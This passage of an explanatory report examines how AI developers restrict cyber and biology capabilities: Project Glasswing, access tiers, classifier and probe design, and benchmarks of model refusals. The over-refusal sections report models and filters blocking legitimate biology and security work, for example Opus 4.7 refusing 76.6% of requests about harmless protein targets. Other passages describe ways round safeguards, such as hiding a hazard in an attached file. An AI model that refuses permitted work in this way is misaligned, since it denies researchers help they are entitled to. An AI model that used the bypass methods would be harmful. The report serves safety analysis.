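The last premise, that nothing milder would work, has become less convincing over time. In May Anthropic said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos Preview to the public. It had chosen to test new safeguards on a less capable Opus model first. By August it had adopted an intermediate measure. Users of Claude Security could have Mythos 5 scan code and receive a list of flaws and suggested patches, but they could not give the model instructions, so they could not ask it for an exploit. Anthropic was also working with security firms to build Mythos 5 into their products in the same way.

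This measure is an alternative to denying defenders access, but it does not remove all the risk. A description of an unpatched flaw helps an attacker, and anyone can download open-source code and submit it for scanning, so the product needs a way to check whose code it is. The measure would not help much in biology, where the output itself, such as the design of a more dangerous virus, may be the hazard.

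### Why biology and cybersecurity need different restrictions

In cybersecurity, defenders need the same skill that makes a model dangerous, which is the ability to find flaws in software. A developer who withholds this ability from everyone also prevents defenders from using it to fix those flaws. A patch is easy to copy and protects every user who installs it, so temporarily restricting a model to defenders can bring a lasting benefit. Defenders can fix the flaws the model finds, leaving fewer for attackers to find when they later get a similar model.

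The benefit is temporary, because programmers keep writing code with new flaws and stronger models find flaws that weaker ones missed. Many devices also go unpatched for years. A published patch can even help attackers for a while, since they can study it to find the flaw and attack users who have not updated.

Biological defence is much slower than patching software. Maintainers take two weeks on average to patch a severe flaw found by Mythos Preview. The first COVID-19 vaccines took about eleven months to get from the virus's published genetic sequence to authorisation, which was exceptionally fast, and manufacturers then had to make billions of doses. A head start of a few months would therefore do little to help a population withstand an engineered virus.

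Few legitimate users need the most dangerous biological knowledge. Even a vaccine developer rarely needs a method for making a virus spread more easily, so withholding that method from nearly everyone hinders little legitimate work. But real filters are much broader than this, and the argument for withholding the worst knowledge does not justify blocking most questions about pathogens.

The argument therefore supports narrow restrictions lasting many years in biology, provided that open models do not make them pointless. In cybersecurity, it supports short restrictions with generous exceptions, because each month of delay also holds back defenders.

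### Differential access

When the same capability helps both attackers and defenders, a developer can try to get it to defenders first, a strategy called differential access. It includes keeping the capability away from attackers, as a filter does, but also helping defenders use it through early access, funding or technical help.

A developer first estimates how capable the model is. AISI has a scale that runs from 0, for no cybersecurity skill, through 4, for the skill of an expert, to 6, for that of a well-resourced state. The highest score in any area counts, so a developer would treat a model that reached level 2 in one kind of hacking and level 5 in another as a level 5 model. The developer then considers whether each possible user could make good use of the model and keep it secure, and how many other people depend on that user's work. There are three broad options:

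- Promote Access, for lower-risk models: the developer makes the model widely available, perhaps with open weights, and encourages important defenders to adopt it.
- Manage Access, for models of medium risk: vetted defenders get more of the model's abilities than the public does.
- Deny by Default, for the highest-risk models, such as one that could give a small criminal group the abilities of a state: only a few defenders get access, under close monitoring.

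Even the strictest option gives defenders something. A developer following the middle option might set up tiers like these:

| Tier | Who qualifies | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Makers of major operating systems, security vendors, large software suppliers | The full model with minimal safeguards, including the ability to automate plainly malicious operations for testing |
| 2 | Smaller security firms, startups, independent researchers | Reduced safeguards: they can develop an exploit to prove that a flaw is real, but not a detailed plan to attack a particular target |
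| 3 | Everyone else | The ordinary model, with its limits on dual-use requests |

Companies in the top tier qualify partly because an attack on them would spread to their customers. They can also afford the security staff to keep thieves from using their access. They need that staff because early access to a powerful hacking model makes anyone a more attractive target.

The tiers favour organisations that already have good security. Criminals often attack hospitals, schools and water utilities, many of which cannot afford even basic protection and would struggle to qualify. A developer can try to protect them indirectly by giving access to the companies that supply their software. Alternatively, a government or developer could keep the model to itself and use it to test other organisations' defences for them.

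### Project Glasswing

Anthropic put a version of this strategy into practice on 7 April 2026, when it announced Project Glasswing. It gave its model Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners: three cloud providers (Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services), four makers of devices, chips or network equipment (Apple, NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom), the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic had no plans to make the model generally available. It chose the launch partners mainly because their systems make up a very large part of what attackers around the world can target.

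The company committed up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and gave $4 million in cash to open-source security organisations. Partners could use Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own code, test finished programs without seeing the source code, and run penetration tests.

On 2 June Anthropic announced that it would add about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries. The group included more companies in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Many of the new partners were vendors or nonprofits whose code other organisations rely on. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before receiving access. In October Anthropic moved Glasswing members into the highest tier of its verification programme.

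Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an initial update published on 22 May, reported that the company's roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Most partners had found hundreds each, and several estimated that they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them severe. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Opus 4.6.

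Anthropic separately scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Mythos Preview reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. By then reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, had examined 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed 90.6% as real but only 62.4% as high or critical. The model was therefore better at recognising flaws than at judging their severity.

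### The patching bottleneck

After a defender finds a flaw, users remain at risk until someone confirms it, tells the maintainer, writes and tests a patch, and gets users to install it. In May Anthropic acknowledged that progress now depended on these steps rather than on finding flaws. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down its reports because they needed more time to write patches. The main objection to Glasswing is that giving defenders a better way to find flaws does little good if they cannot fix them any faster.

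That objection can be checked against the open-source figures. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post on an open-source security mailing list, recorded the company's first count of reports and patches in May. Anthropic (2026) last updated the dashboard on 2 November.

| Open-source flaws found by Claude models | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
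| Possible flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a known patch doubled, from 6% to 12%. But the number of reported flaws without a known patch nearly tripled, because Anthropic reported flaws much faster than maintainers fixed them.

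In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches: maintainers were still early in the customary 90 days before a finder publishes a flaw, some had probably issued patches without announcing them, and the maintainers were overloaded. By November the 90 days had passed, so only the last two reasons could still explain what had happened to the reports from May. Even if all 629 patches were for those 1,596 early reports, at least 967 of them (61%) would still have had no known patch more than five months later. Many of the early reports went out without human review and probably included false alarms, which needed no patch. The result is still poor for a programme meant to fix flaws before attackers could find them.

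Anthropic also publishes a ledger of individual findings, which shows even fewer fixes. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, reported that the ledger listed 202 findings as fixed in September. By November it listed only 217, which Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gave as the project's total. The dashboard's count of 629 is probably closer to the truth, because Anthropic updates the ledger infrequently and in bulk, and VulnCheck's own count of 442 published flaws is already twice the number that the ledger marks as fixed. But published flaws need not have patches, and Anthropic has not explained why its two counts differ so much.

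VulnCheck also asks how Anthropic's rate of confirmed findings could rise to 94.2% when the ledger now marks more than 1,650 findings as duplicates. This is possible because reviewers count a bug as valid if it is real, even when someone else has already reported it or the maintainer does not intend to fix it. A high rate is therefore evidence that the model seldom reports bugs that don't exist, but not that its reports are useful. The duplicates may mean that other people are finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait, though much of the sudden increase in duplicates could come from a single update to the ledger.

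Human review has become a bottleneck. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (8 October 2026) reported that people had been able to review only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. Less than four weeks later, the total had grown by almost 9,000, but the number reviewed had barely changed. Anthropic also lacked the capacity to report many of the bugs it had confirmed.

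Anthropic responded by letting maintainers opt in to receive findings that no human had reviewed. Its *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends the service only for projects that already keep up with verified reports of severe flaws. Maintainers who opt in get reports sooner but must sort the real flaws from the false ones themselves. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had published 34 of the scanner's reports when VulnCheck looked. They had decided that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities, accepted six as low severity, and not yet assessed the other nine. This one project's experience suggests how much work the reviewers had been saving maintainers, though it does not discredit Anthropic's reviewed findings.

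One good reply to the objection is that the open-source figures leave out most of what Glasswing's partners did. A company that scans its own code has paid staff who can fix it, while many open-source maintainers are volunteers who must first hear about the problem from someone else. Mozilla made 271 fixes in a single release, and a Palo Alto Networks release had more than five times the usual number of patches, which suggests that partners fixed flaws much faster. But Anthropic's May update doesn't give a total for the partners' fixes, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 10,000 severe flaws remain.

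The other reply is that the number of patches is a poor measure of their value. VulnCheck attributes only about 0.5% of the flaws published in 2026 to Anthropic, but that percentage gives a minor bug in an obscure program the same weight as the wolfSSL flaw. A few patches in software that billions of people use could justify the whole project. But that would not excuse leaving thousands of other reports unresolved, especially since Anthropic now holds a large store of unpatched flaws that an attacker would want to steal.

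Money can help with the bottleneck if it pays for people's time, which is the scarce resource. Anthropic's Defender Advantage Fund, announced in August, offers $35 million for open-source security, but in credits for using Claude. The credits have some value because models can write patches and sort reports, but they don't pay a volunteer to check whether a patch breaks something else. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports that outside experts made the same point in October, after Anthropic widened access again. A developer that wants differential access to work has to choose defenders who can fix what they find, or fund the fixes too.

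### How long the lead lasted

The length of the defenders' lead depends on what counts as catching up. Partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks when Anthropic announced it, and GPT-5.5 was comparable by 30 April. Measured against another company's public model, the lead was probably no more than two or three months, which is less than the 90 days customarily allowed for fixing a single flaw. But GPT-5.5 came with safeguards, so its release did not give attackers unrestricted use of a comparable model.

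Models that anyone can download took longer to catch up. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The Chinese company Moonshot AI then released Kimi K3. In joint British and American tests, it did better than GLM-5.2 but was still well behind the leading American models on offensive tasks, according to The Decoder.

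Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, closed much of the gap. Moonshot released the model in October and published the weights in November. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the two models performed similarly on three new cyber ranges with stronger defences than earlier ones, and neither completed the hardest range. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and AISI did not have to modify it or trick it into helping. Each successful attack cost about $42, according to Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026).

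The lead over freely available models thus lasted about seven months from the April announcement, at least for breaking into networks. It may be longer for finding and exploiting new flaws in hardened software. Kimi K3 had failed the hardest levels of ExploitBench, and results on the new ranges do not show that its successor can pass them. Anthropic also has newer models than Mythos 5, so its partners keep some advantage. In June, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have models like Mythos Preview within six to twelve months, and the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 on AISI's ranges arrived five months later.

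Seven months was long enough for a well-staffed company to scan its products, fix the worst flaws and ship several updates, but many open-source maintainers needed longer. In the month Kimi K3.1 Pro became available for anyone to download, 4,458 of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them still had no known patch.

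## Restriction by content through refusals, classifiers and weaker models

Anthropic and OpenAI know little about most of their users, so the restrictions that apply to everyone have to be based on content, meaning the text of the request and the answer, and any attached files.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a user of Fable 5.1 uploads the source code of a web application and asks for a working exploit against its login page. An input classifier can screen the request before the main model answers it. If the classifier lets the request through, the main model may still refuse, or refuse only in part by explaining the flaw and suggesting a fix without writing the attack. If the model starts writing the exploit, an output classifier can flag it. Output checks are useful because a question that looks harmless sometimes leads to a dangerous answer.

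When a classifier flags an exchange, the system can block the answer, pause it while a slower check runs, or fall back to a weaker model. Anthropic mostly uses fallback for its Fable models. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, flagged cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8 on most interfaces. Some users get only a refusal. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because the system refused some test prompts and sent others to Opus 4.8.

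A mistaken flag does less harm when the request falls back to a weaker model, because a programmer with a harmless question still gets an answer from a good model. Fallback helps a user who wants an exploit less, because Opus models have their own classifiers that also block exploit development by default, so the request may fail again.

### How a classifier learns what to block

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how the company trains these classifiers. Researchers write a "constitution", a list of rules about which content to allow and which to forbid. The rules allow recipes for mustard, for example, but forbid recipes for mustard gas. Claude then writes many example requests and answers for each class of content, and the researchers vary the language and style of these examples. They train the classifiers on the results and, to limit over-refusal, on harmless questions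 written by a contractor. To block something new, Anthropic can rewrite the rules and generate new examples without waiting for attackers to supply them.

For Fable 5.1's cyber classifiers, Anthropic started with a collection of forbidden exchanges and added attacks generated by automated testers. It gave extra weight to long tasks that a model does mostly on its own, because these make large-scale abuse possible.

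The first classifiers checked requests and answers separately, and they increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a successor that adds only about 1%. It checks each answer together with the question, in two stages. First, a probe screens every exchange by applying a simple formula to the model's activations, which are numbers the model already computes as it writes. The probe passes suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier, so a mistaken flag from the probe uses some extra computation but does not by itself cause a refusal.

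According to the system's research paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the system relies on the probe alone when the probe's score is below a threshold. Above the threshold, it averages the scores of the probe and the larger classifier. The scores are log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. If the probe estimates that probability at 88% and the larger classifier at 5%, their log-odds are about 2 and −3, which average to −0.5, or a probability of about 38%. Whether the system then blocks the answer depends on the developer's cut-off.

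*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper by Google researchers, studies a similar design. The system calls a more expensive language model only when the probe's score falls between two thresholds. Widening the gap between the thresholds increases the number of calls to that model and the computing bill.

In a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's two-stage system refused 0.05% of harmless queries, 87% fewer than the original system. But most people who use Claude never ask about pathogens or nerve agents, so an average over all traffic can hide much higher error rates among specialists. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the full paper on the original system, the classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, which contains PhD-level questions. Larger classifiers generally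 made fewer of these mistakes, so the paper attributes most of the problem to the classifiers' limited ability to interpret technical material, which developers can expect to improve.

### Why developers put checks outside the model

A model learns to refuse through the same training that teaches it to follow instructions. A prompt that changes how the model interprets its task can therefore also change whether it refuses. A separate classifier only labels content. People can still fool it, but they have to fool both the classifier and the model at once.

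Anthropic measured how much classifiers help by using 10,000 machine-written prompts designed to get past safeguards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, blocked 14% of them by itself, and the system blocked more than 95% when the first generation of classifiers was added.

Refusals can also weaken unexpectedly from one version of a model to the next. SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra before OpenAI released it on 17 November, and found that an early version with its classifiers switched off refused only 2.1% of requests on one benchmark of hazardous biology requests. Earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them under the same conditions. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that again refused every request. The versions with full production safeguards blocked every request throughout the assessment, because the classifiers stopped requests that the model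 would have answered.

In OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, the model's refusals still stopped nearly all advanced security requests after OpenAI removed the classifiers. A developer who kept only one of the two layers would have been badly exposed in one of these cases. The weak refusals in the early GPT-6.2 Astra would have mattered most for trusted access, because a developer may switch off the classifiers for vetted users. SecureBio's finding concerns a single benchmark and a version that OpenAI corrected before release. It still shows that a developer has to test each layer with the others turned off, because a working classifier can hide the fact that a model has stopped refusing.

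Two layers help most when they fail on different requests. Suppose a model fails to refuse one harmful request in ten and a classifier misses one in twenty. If the failures are independent, only one harmful request in 200 gets past both. If the model answers every harmful request that the classifier misses, one in twenty gets through, the same as with the classifier alone. *Constitutional Classifiers++* offers some evidence that Anthropic's layers complement each other. The probe's scores correlated less with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores did with each other. The probe and the classifier together also stopped more attacks than either did alone.

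### Prohibited uses and dual uses

A developer still has to decide what the classifiers should block. For Fable 5, Anthropic divided cybersecurity requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware or spyware; sabotaging power or water systems; sending stolen data out of a network | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; developing exploits; gaining extra privileges on a machine; testing industrial control systems | Block by default |
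| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Secure coding; fixing known flaws; analysing logs; taking malware apart to study it | Allow, apart from false alarms |

According to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, approval under the company's Cyber Verification Program can lift the blocks on high-risk dual uses but not those on prohibited uses.

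Anthropic prohibits an activity when it helps attackers far more than defenders, is overtly criminal, or could cause very great harm. But the company concedes that defenders regularly use some prohibited techniques, such as evading security software. A red team, which imitates attackers to test an organisation's defences, may need to know whether that software would detect a real intruder. Anthropic therefore weighs harms against benefits in deciding what to prohibit, and may move items in or out of the category. For high-risk dual uses, the company accepts that whether work is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing it and with whose permission.

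Searching for vulnerabilities is the hardest activity to classify as allowed or blocked. With Fable 5, Anthropic tried to block searches for flaws that other widely available models could not find. A classifier can hardly apply that rule reliably, because nobody knows how obscure a flaw is until someone has found it. Fable 5.1 has a more practical rule. Anyone may use it to look for flaws in source code, but its classifiers block the same search in compiled binaries, which are programs without their human-readable code. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code of the software they protect, while attackers often have only the binary. The rule separates the two groups imperfectly, since anyone can download the source code of an open-source program. The classifiers still block penetration testing and exploit development in either case.

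Anthropic's tests give good support for restricting exploit development more strictly than the search for flaws. In one test, models had to find and exploit flaws in open-source software. Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1, found something in 78.7% of trials, and Opus 5 in 79.4%. But Mythos 5.1 seized control of the program, which earns the top score, on 17 targets, compared with four for Opus 5. In a separate test on known Firefox flaws, Mythos 5.1 wrote a working exploit in 98.0% of trials and Opus 5 in 52.4%. The public can already use Opus 5 to search source code for flaws. These results suggest that allowing the same search on Fable 5.1 gives attackers little extra help, while allowing exploit development would give them a great deal.

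### Fable, Mythos and the weaker model

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that this is also true of the current versions.

On Fable 5.1, the biology fallback to Opus 5 is much broader than the cyber fallback to Opus 4.8. It covers most professional research and development, including virology, toxicology and molecular design.

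The classifiers fired consistently across all the cyber capability tests that Anthropic ran on Fable 5.1, so the model performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 gives no uplift over Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. The tests support that conclusion only for requests the classifiers catch. Test tasks are fairly easy to catch because they are openly about hacking, while an attacker would have reason to hide the purpose of a request.

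Because the two versions share weights, any difference in their scores also roughly measures how much the safeguards reduce performance on ordinary work. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding by AI agents, Anthropic reports 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1. It reports a much smaller gap between the newer versions on a test of scientific research, with 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 74.6% for Fable 5.2.

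Fallback also requires a model that is weak in the dangerous areas, and Anthropic's cheaper models keep improving. With its safeguards off, Opus 5.5 outscored Mythos 5.1 on two cybersecurity tests and on protein design. Such a model would need strong safeguards to be a safe fallback. An older fallback model avoids this problem, but its answers fall further behind those of the model the user chose.

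### What the 2026 recalibrations measured

A classifier gives each request a score, and the developer decides how high the score must be before the system intervenes. A lower cut-off catches more harmful requests but also stops more harmless ones. Anthropic deliberately sets the cut-off low enough to catch a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any previous launch, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

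Anthropic tightened the cyber safeguards further in June, after Amazon researchers reported a way around them. It trained a new classifier that stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding and debugging. Anthropic's tests had shown that several weaker models could also find the vulnerabilities that the report showed Fable 5 finding. The new classifier therefore interrupted programmers more often to block help that attackers could mostly get elsewhere.

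The next two changes went in the other direction. In August Anthropic reported that, in its own testing, the rewritten biology rules had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. Three weeks later, it described the 85% more narrowly, as a fall in how often the safeguards fired on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. Both descriptions could be roughly true if most fallbacks had come from people asking about symptoms or homework. The classifier still redirects professional biologists' research questions, so the figure doesn't mean they got 85% more of their work done.

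Anthropic also describes the cybersecurity figure, about 60%, in two ways. In its summary of the September release, it reports 60% fewer false positives. In the detailed account, it says that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session than under Fable 5's previous safeguards. These quantities differ because an intervention can be correct. Anthropic attributes part of the drop to its decision to allow searches for flaws in source code. The old rules blocked these searches intentionally, so allowing them loosened the policy without necessarily making the classifier more accurate. Anthropic does not separate the effect of this change from that of any improvement in accuracy.

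Both percentages are relative, so they do not show how often the safeguards still interrupt ordinary users. A fall from ten interventions per hundred sessions to four is a 60% reduction, and so is a fall from one to 0.4. The changes helped these users, but Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

### Why most flags are false alarms

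Even an accurate classifier will mostly flag innocent people if attackers are rare. If a developer received a million requests, ten of them malicious, a classifier that detected 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would flag about 10,000 harmless requests and nine or ten malicious ones.

- Of the ten malicious requests, it flags 9.5 on average.
- Of the 999,990 harmless requests, it flags about 10,000.
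- Only about one flag in 1,050 is therefore malicious.

In general, if *b* is the share of requests that are malicious, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the probability that a flagged request is malicious is *db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*)). When *b* is tiny, this probability depends heavily on *f*. In the example, perfect detection would add only half a malicious request to the flagged total. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.05%, the refusal rate Anthropic reported for harmless queries to Sonnet 4.5, would reduce the number of false alarms to about 500. Even then, only about one flagged request in 54 would be malicious.

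Those 500 false alarms would be spread unevenly. Wybitul estimates that 0.85% of queries concern pathogens, or 8,500 in a million. If all the false alarms fell on these queries, the classifier would wrongly stop about 6% of harmless pathogen questions while its overall error rate stayed at 0.05%.

A single flag is therefore very poor evidence against a user. It can justify having a weaker model answer one request, which is a small inconvenience to an innocent person, but not closing an account. The classifier is still useful because it stops 95% of the malicious requests, and a developer may reasonably accept thousands of small inconveniences to prevent one catastrophe.

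Better classifiers can reduce false positives, but even a classifier with none would block some legitimate dual-use work. Anthropic's system card defines a false positive as a flag on something the classifier is not intended to block. Under that definition, a flag counts as correct when it stops a penetration tester's request for an exploit or a vaccine researcher's question about a virus.

A developer can rely on the content of a request alone when the answer should be the same for everyone. It can refuse all requests to write ransomware, for example, and answer any question about what a blood test means. When a user asks for an exploit or a virology protocol, whether to help also depends on who is asking, and a classifier can at best identify what kind of help the user wants.

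## What over-refusal costs biologists and security researchers

Over-refusal, the blocking of legitimate requests, hinders users whether or not the developer intended the block. In the simplest case, a scientist asks a question and gets no answer or a weaker model's answer. A refusal can do more damage when it interrupts a longer task. An AI agent designing a protein may predict a structure, propose sequences and then test them in simulation, and a refusal at any step can end the task. If each of ten steps had an independent 5% chance of a refusal that ended the task, about 40% of such tasks would never finish. Researchers also learn which subjects lead to refusals and stop asking about them, so some work is never attempted. Testers can measure how often a model blocks questions by sending it samples, and how often it interrupts tasks by running agents through whole tasks, but they can't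 count the requests that researchers never make.

### Legitimate research and hidden hazards

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 107 biology tasks written by 14 specialists. The 61 "Routine" tasks are adapted from published research and often contain alarming words, such as "pathogen" or "immune evasion". One task is to design peptides that bind to a cobra toxin, which resembles work on antivenoms. The 46 "Red-Team" tasks are fictional and conceal a hazard, usually in an attached file. In one, the agent must provide a procedure to produce and purify a protein, and it can discover that the protein is toxic only by analysing the attached sequence.

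The researchers ran every task three times in each of 16 configurations. Each configuration paired a model from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or xAI with a harness, the software that lets the model read files and use tools. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the legitimate Routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the dangerous Red-Team tasks. Anthropic's Opus models refused most often on both. Nearly every configuration refused Routine tasks more often than Red-Team tasks.

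In most configurations, the provider's filters blocked more tasks than the model refused. For example, GPT-5.5's filter stopped 40% of the Routine tasks, while the model itself declined 4%.

Wintermute and colleagues do not claim that the Routine tasks are perfectly safe, and a cautious developer might refuse some of them. They also deliberately made the test hard for filters that read only the prompt, by using alarming words in the legitimate tasks and mostly avoiding them in the dangerous ones. The results show that an attacker who puts the hazard in a data file can often get past safeguards that stop ordinary researchers, but they don't show that a filter would stop an antivenom researcher more readily than someone who openly asked for a weapon.

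Configurations that refused more Routine tasks also refused more Red-Team tasks (correlation 0.91). Wintermute and colleagues take this as a sign that the wording of the request triggers both kinds of refusal. The correlation alone is weak evidence for that, because a provider with strict settings would probably refuse more of everything, whatever the trigger. Half of the 16 configurations used Anthropic models, so they are not independent cases.

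The researchers then asked the agents to judge each task instead of doing it. The agents were told that the task might or might not raise a biosecurity concern, and had to accept or refuse it and choose a reason from a fixed list. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of the Red-Team tasks, compared with 13% when asked to do them. The researchers cautiously suggest that reasoning helps models recognise hidden threats.

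But GPT-5.5 also became much more likely to reject legitimate work. In one configuration, it rejected 20% of the Routine tasks when asked to judge them, in addition to the 40% that the filter had already blocked. Much of the change may therefore be greater caution, with little improvement in telling safe tasks from dangerous ones. This remains uncertain because the filters left few runs in which the model made a decision.

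### BioTIER

Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, measured something simpler, which is how models respond to single questions without files or tools. Fifteen specialists wrote 542 requests, which the researchers, most of them at SecureBio, divided into three sets:

- **Catastrophe Avoidance (249 requests).** These cover a very narrow range of high-risk subjects, such as how to obtain live dangerous pathogens or evade the screening of DNA orders. Models should refuse them for everyone except a few vetted people who test safeguards.
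- **Biomedical DURC (149 requests).** The initials stand for "dual-use research of concern". The subjects include general methods for engineering viruses and for measuring how much virus a sample contains. Models should refuse the public but answer verified researchers.
- **Related Biology (144 requests).** These are questions about ordinary biology, along with harmless questions about risky subjects. Models should always answer them.

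Marshall and colleagues put each request to 52 models ten times. The table shows first-round results for some of these models, with the first two sets of requests combined as "risky".

| Model | Risky requests refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.5% | 78.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 86–89% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 95–98% |
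| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | about 98–100% |
| GPT-oss 120B (open weights) | 47.1% | about 98–100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | about 98–100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (open weights) | 5.6% | about 98–100% |

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* concludes that only a minority of generally available models over-refuse. Most of the 52 models tested answered more than 98% of the harmless requests. Even the strictest models seldom refused general biology questions, and the harmless questions they did refuse were mostly close to dangerous subjects.

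This seems inconsistent with the 74% refusal rate on Routine tasks. The results differ partly because BioTIER's harmless questions are mostly short and conceptual, while the Routine tasks are professional analyses. BioTIER also counts a refusal of a dual-use research question as correct, because the person asking is unverified. Many virologists need to measure how much virus is in a sample, but refusing to help them raises Sonnet 4.6's BioTIER score. The 76.3% in the table may be a reasonable guide for a biology student, but it overstates how much help those virologists would get.

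Marshall and colleagues repeated the test on four models in July, a few weeks after the first round. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 73.5% of the risky requests, up 28 percentage points, while the share of harmless ones it answered changed by no more than about two points. Almost all of the refusals came from outside the model, so Google had evidently added a filter. A developer can therefore refuse many more risky requests without blocking many more harmless ones, at least of the kind in BioTIER. Over the same period, GPT-5.5's refusals of risky requests fell by 15 points and Grok 4.20's by 12, so any published refusal rate may be out of date within weeks.

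### Do refusals follow the hazard or the wording?

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tests how changing the hazard affects models' responses, using 47 sets of three protein-design requests that differ mainly in the target protein. In one set, the researcher wants a protein that binds to the human protein EGFR, to a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, or to a staphylococcal toxin that US law tightly controls. The team sent all 141 requests to 19 models, five times each.

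| Model | Refusals, harmless human target | Refusals, most hazardous target | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 78.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 100% | 67.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 29.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 23.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 13.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 3.8 |

A model that responded only to the general subject of protein design would refuse all three versions equally often. Kimi K2.6 nearly did, but Grok 4.20 distinguished sharply between the targets. Anthropic's models became worse at making this distinction, with refusals of requests about harmless targets rising from 33.3% for Opus 4.6 to 76.6% for Opus 4.7. Both refused every request in the most hazardous group, so Opus 4.7's extra strictness brought no gain there.

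A large difference between the columns does not prove good judgement. The requests about hazardous targets describe legitimate research, and a protein that binds to a toxin might be useful as a treatment, but RefusalBench counts refusing these requests as a success. The toxin's name is also in the request, so a filter could respond to the name without assessing what the designed protein would do.

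Refusal rates also varied by task. When the target was a harmless human protein, Anthropic's models refused 10.1% of requests to predict a structure but 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme. Designs are generally easier to misuse than predictions, so the type of task is some guide to hazard, but it is a poor one for ordinary human proteins. The models cited safety policy in nearly all of their refusals, which Weidener and colleagues consider more consistent with a filter and stock replies than with case-by-case reasoning.

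BioTIER adds evidence that strict safeguards can miss real hazards. One theme in its highest-risk set accounted for 42% to 45% of the risky requests that the four strictest Claude models answered. Those four Claude models also refused harmless questions about other risky subjects. Most of the 52 models tested answered every request on the theme, which Marshall and colleagues have not disclosed.

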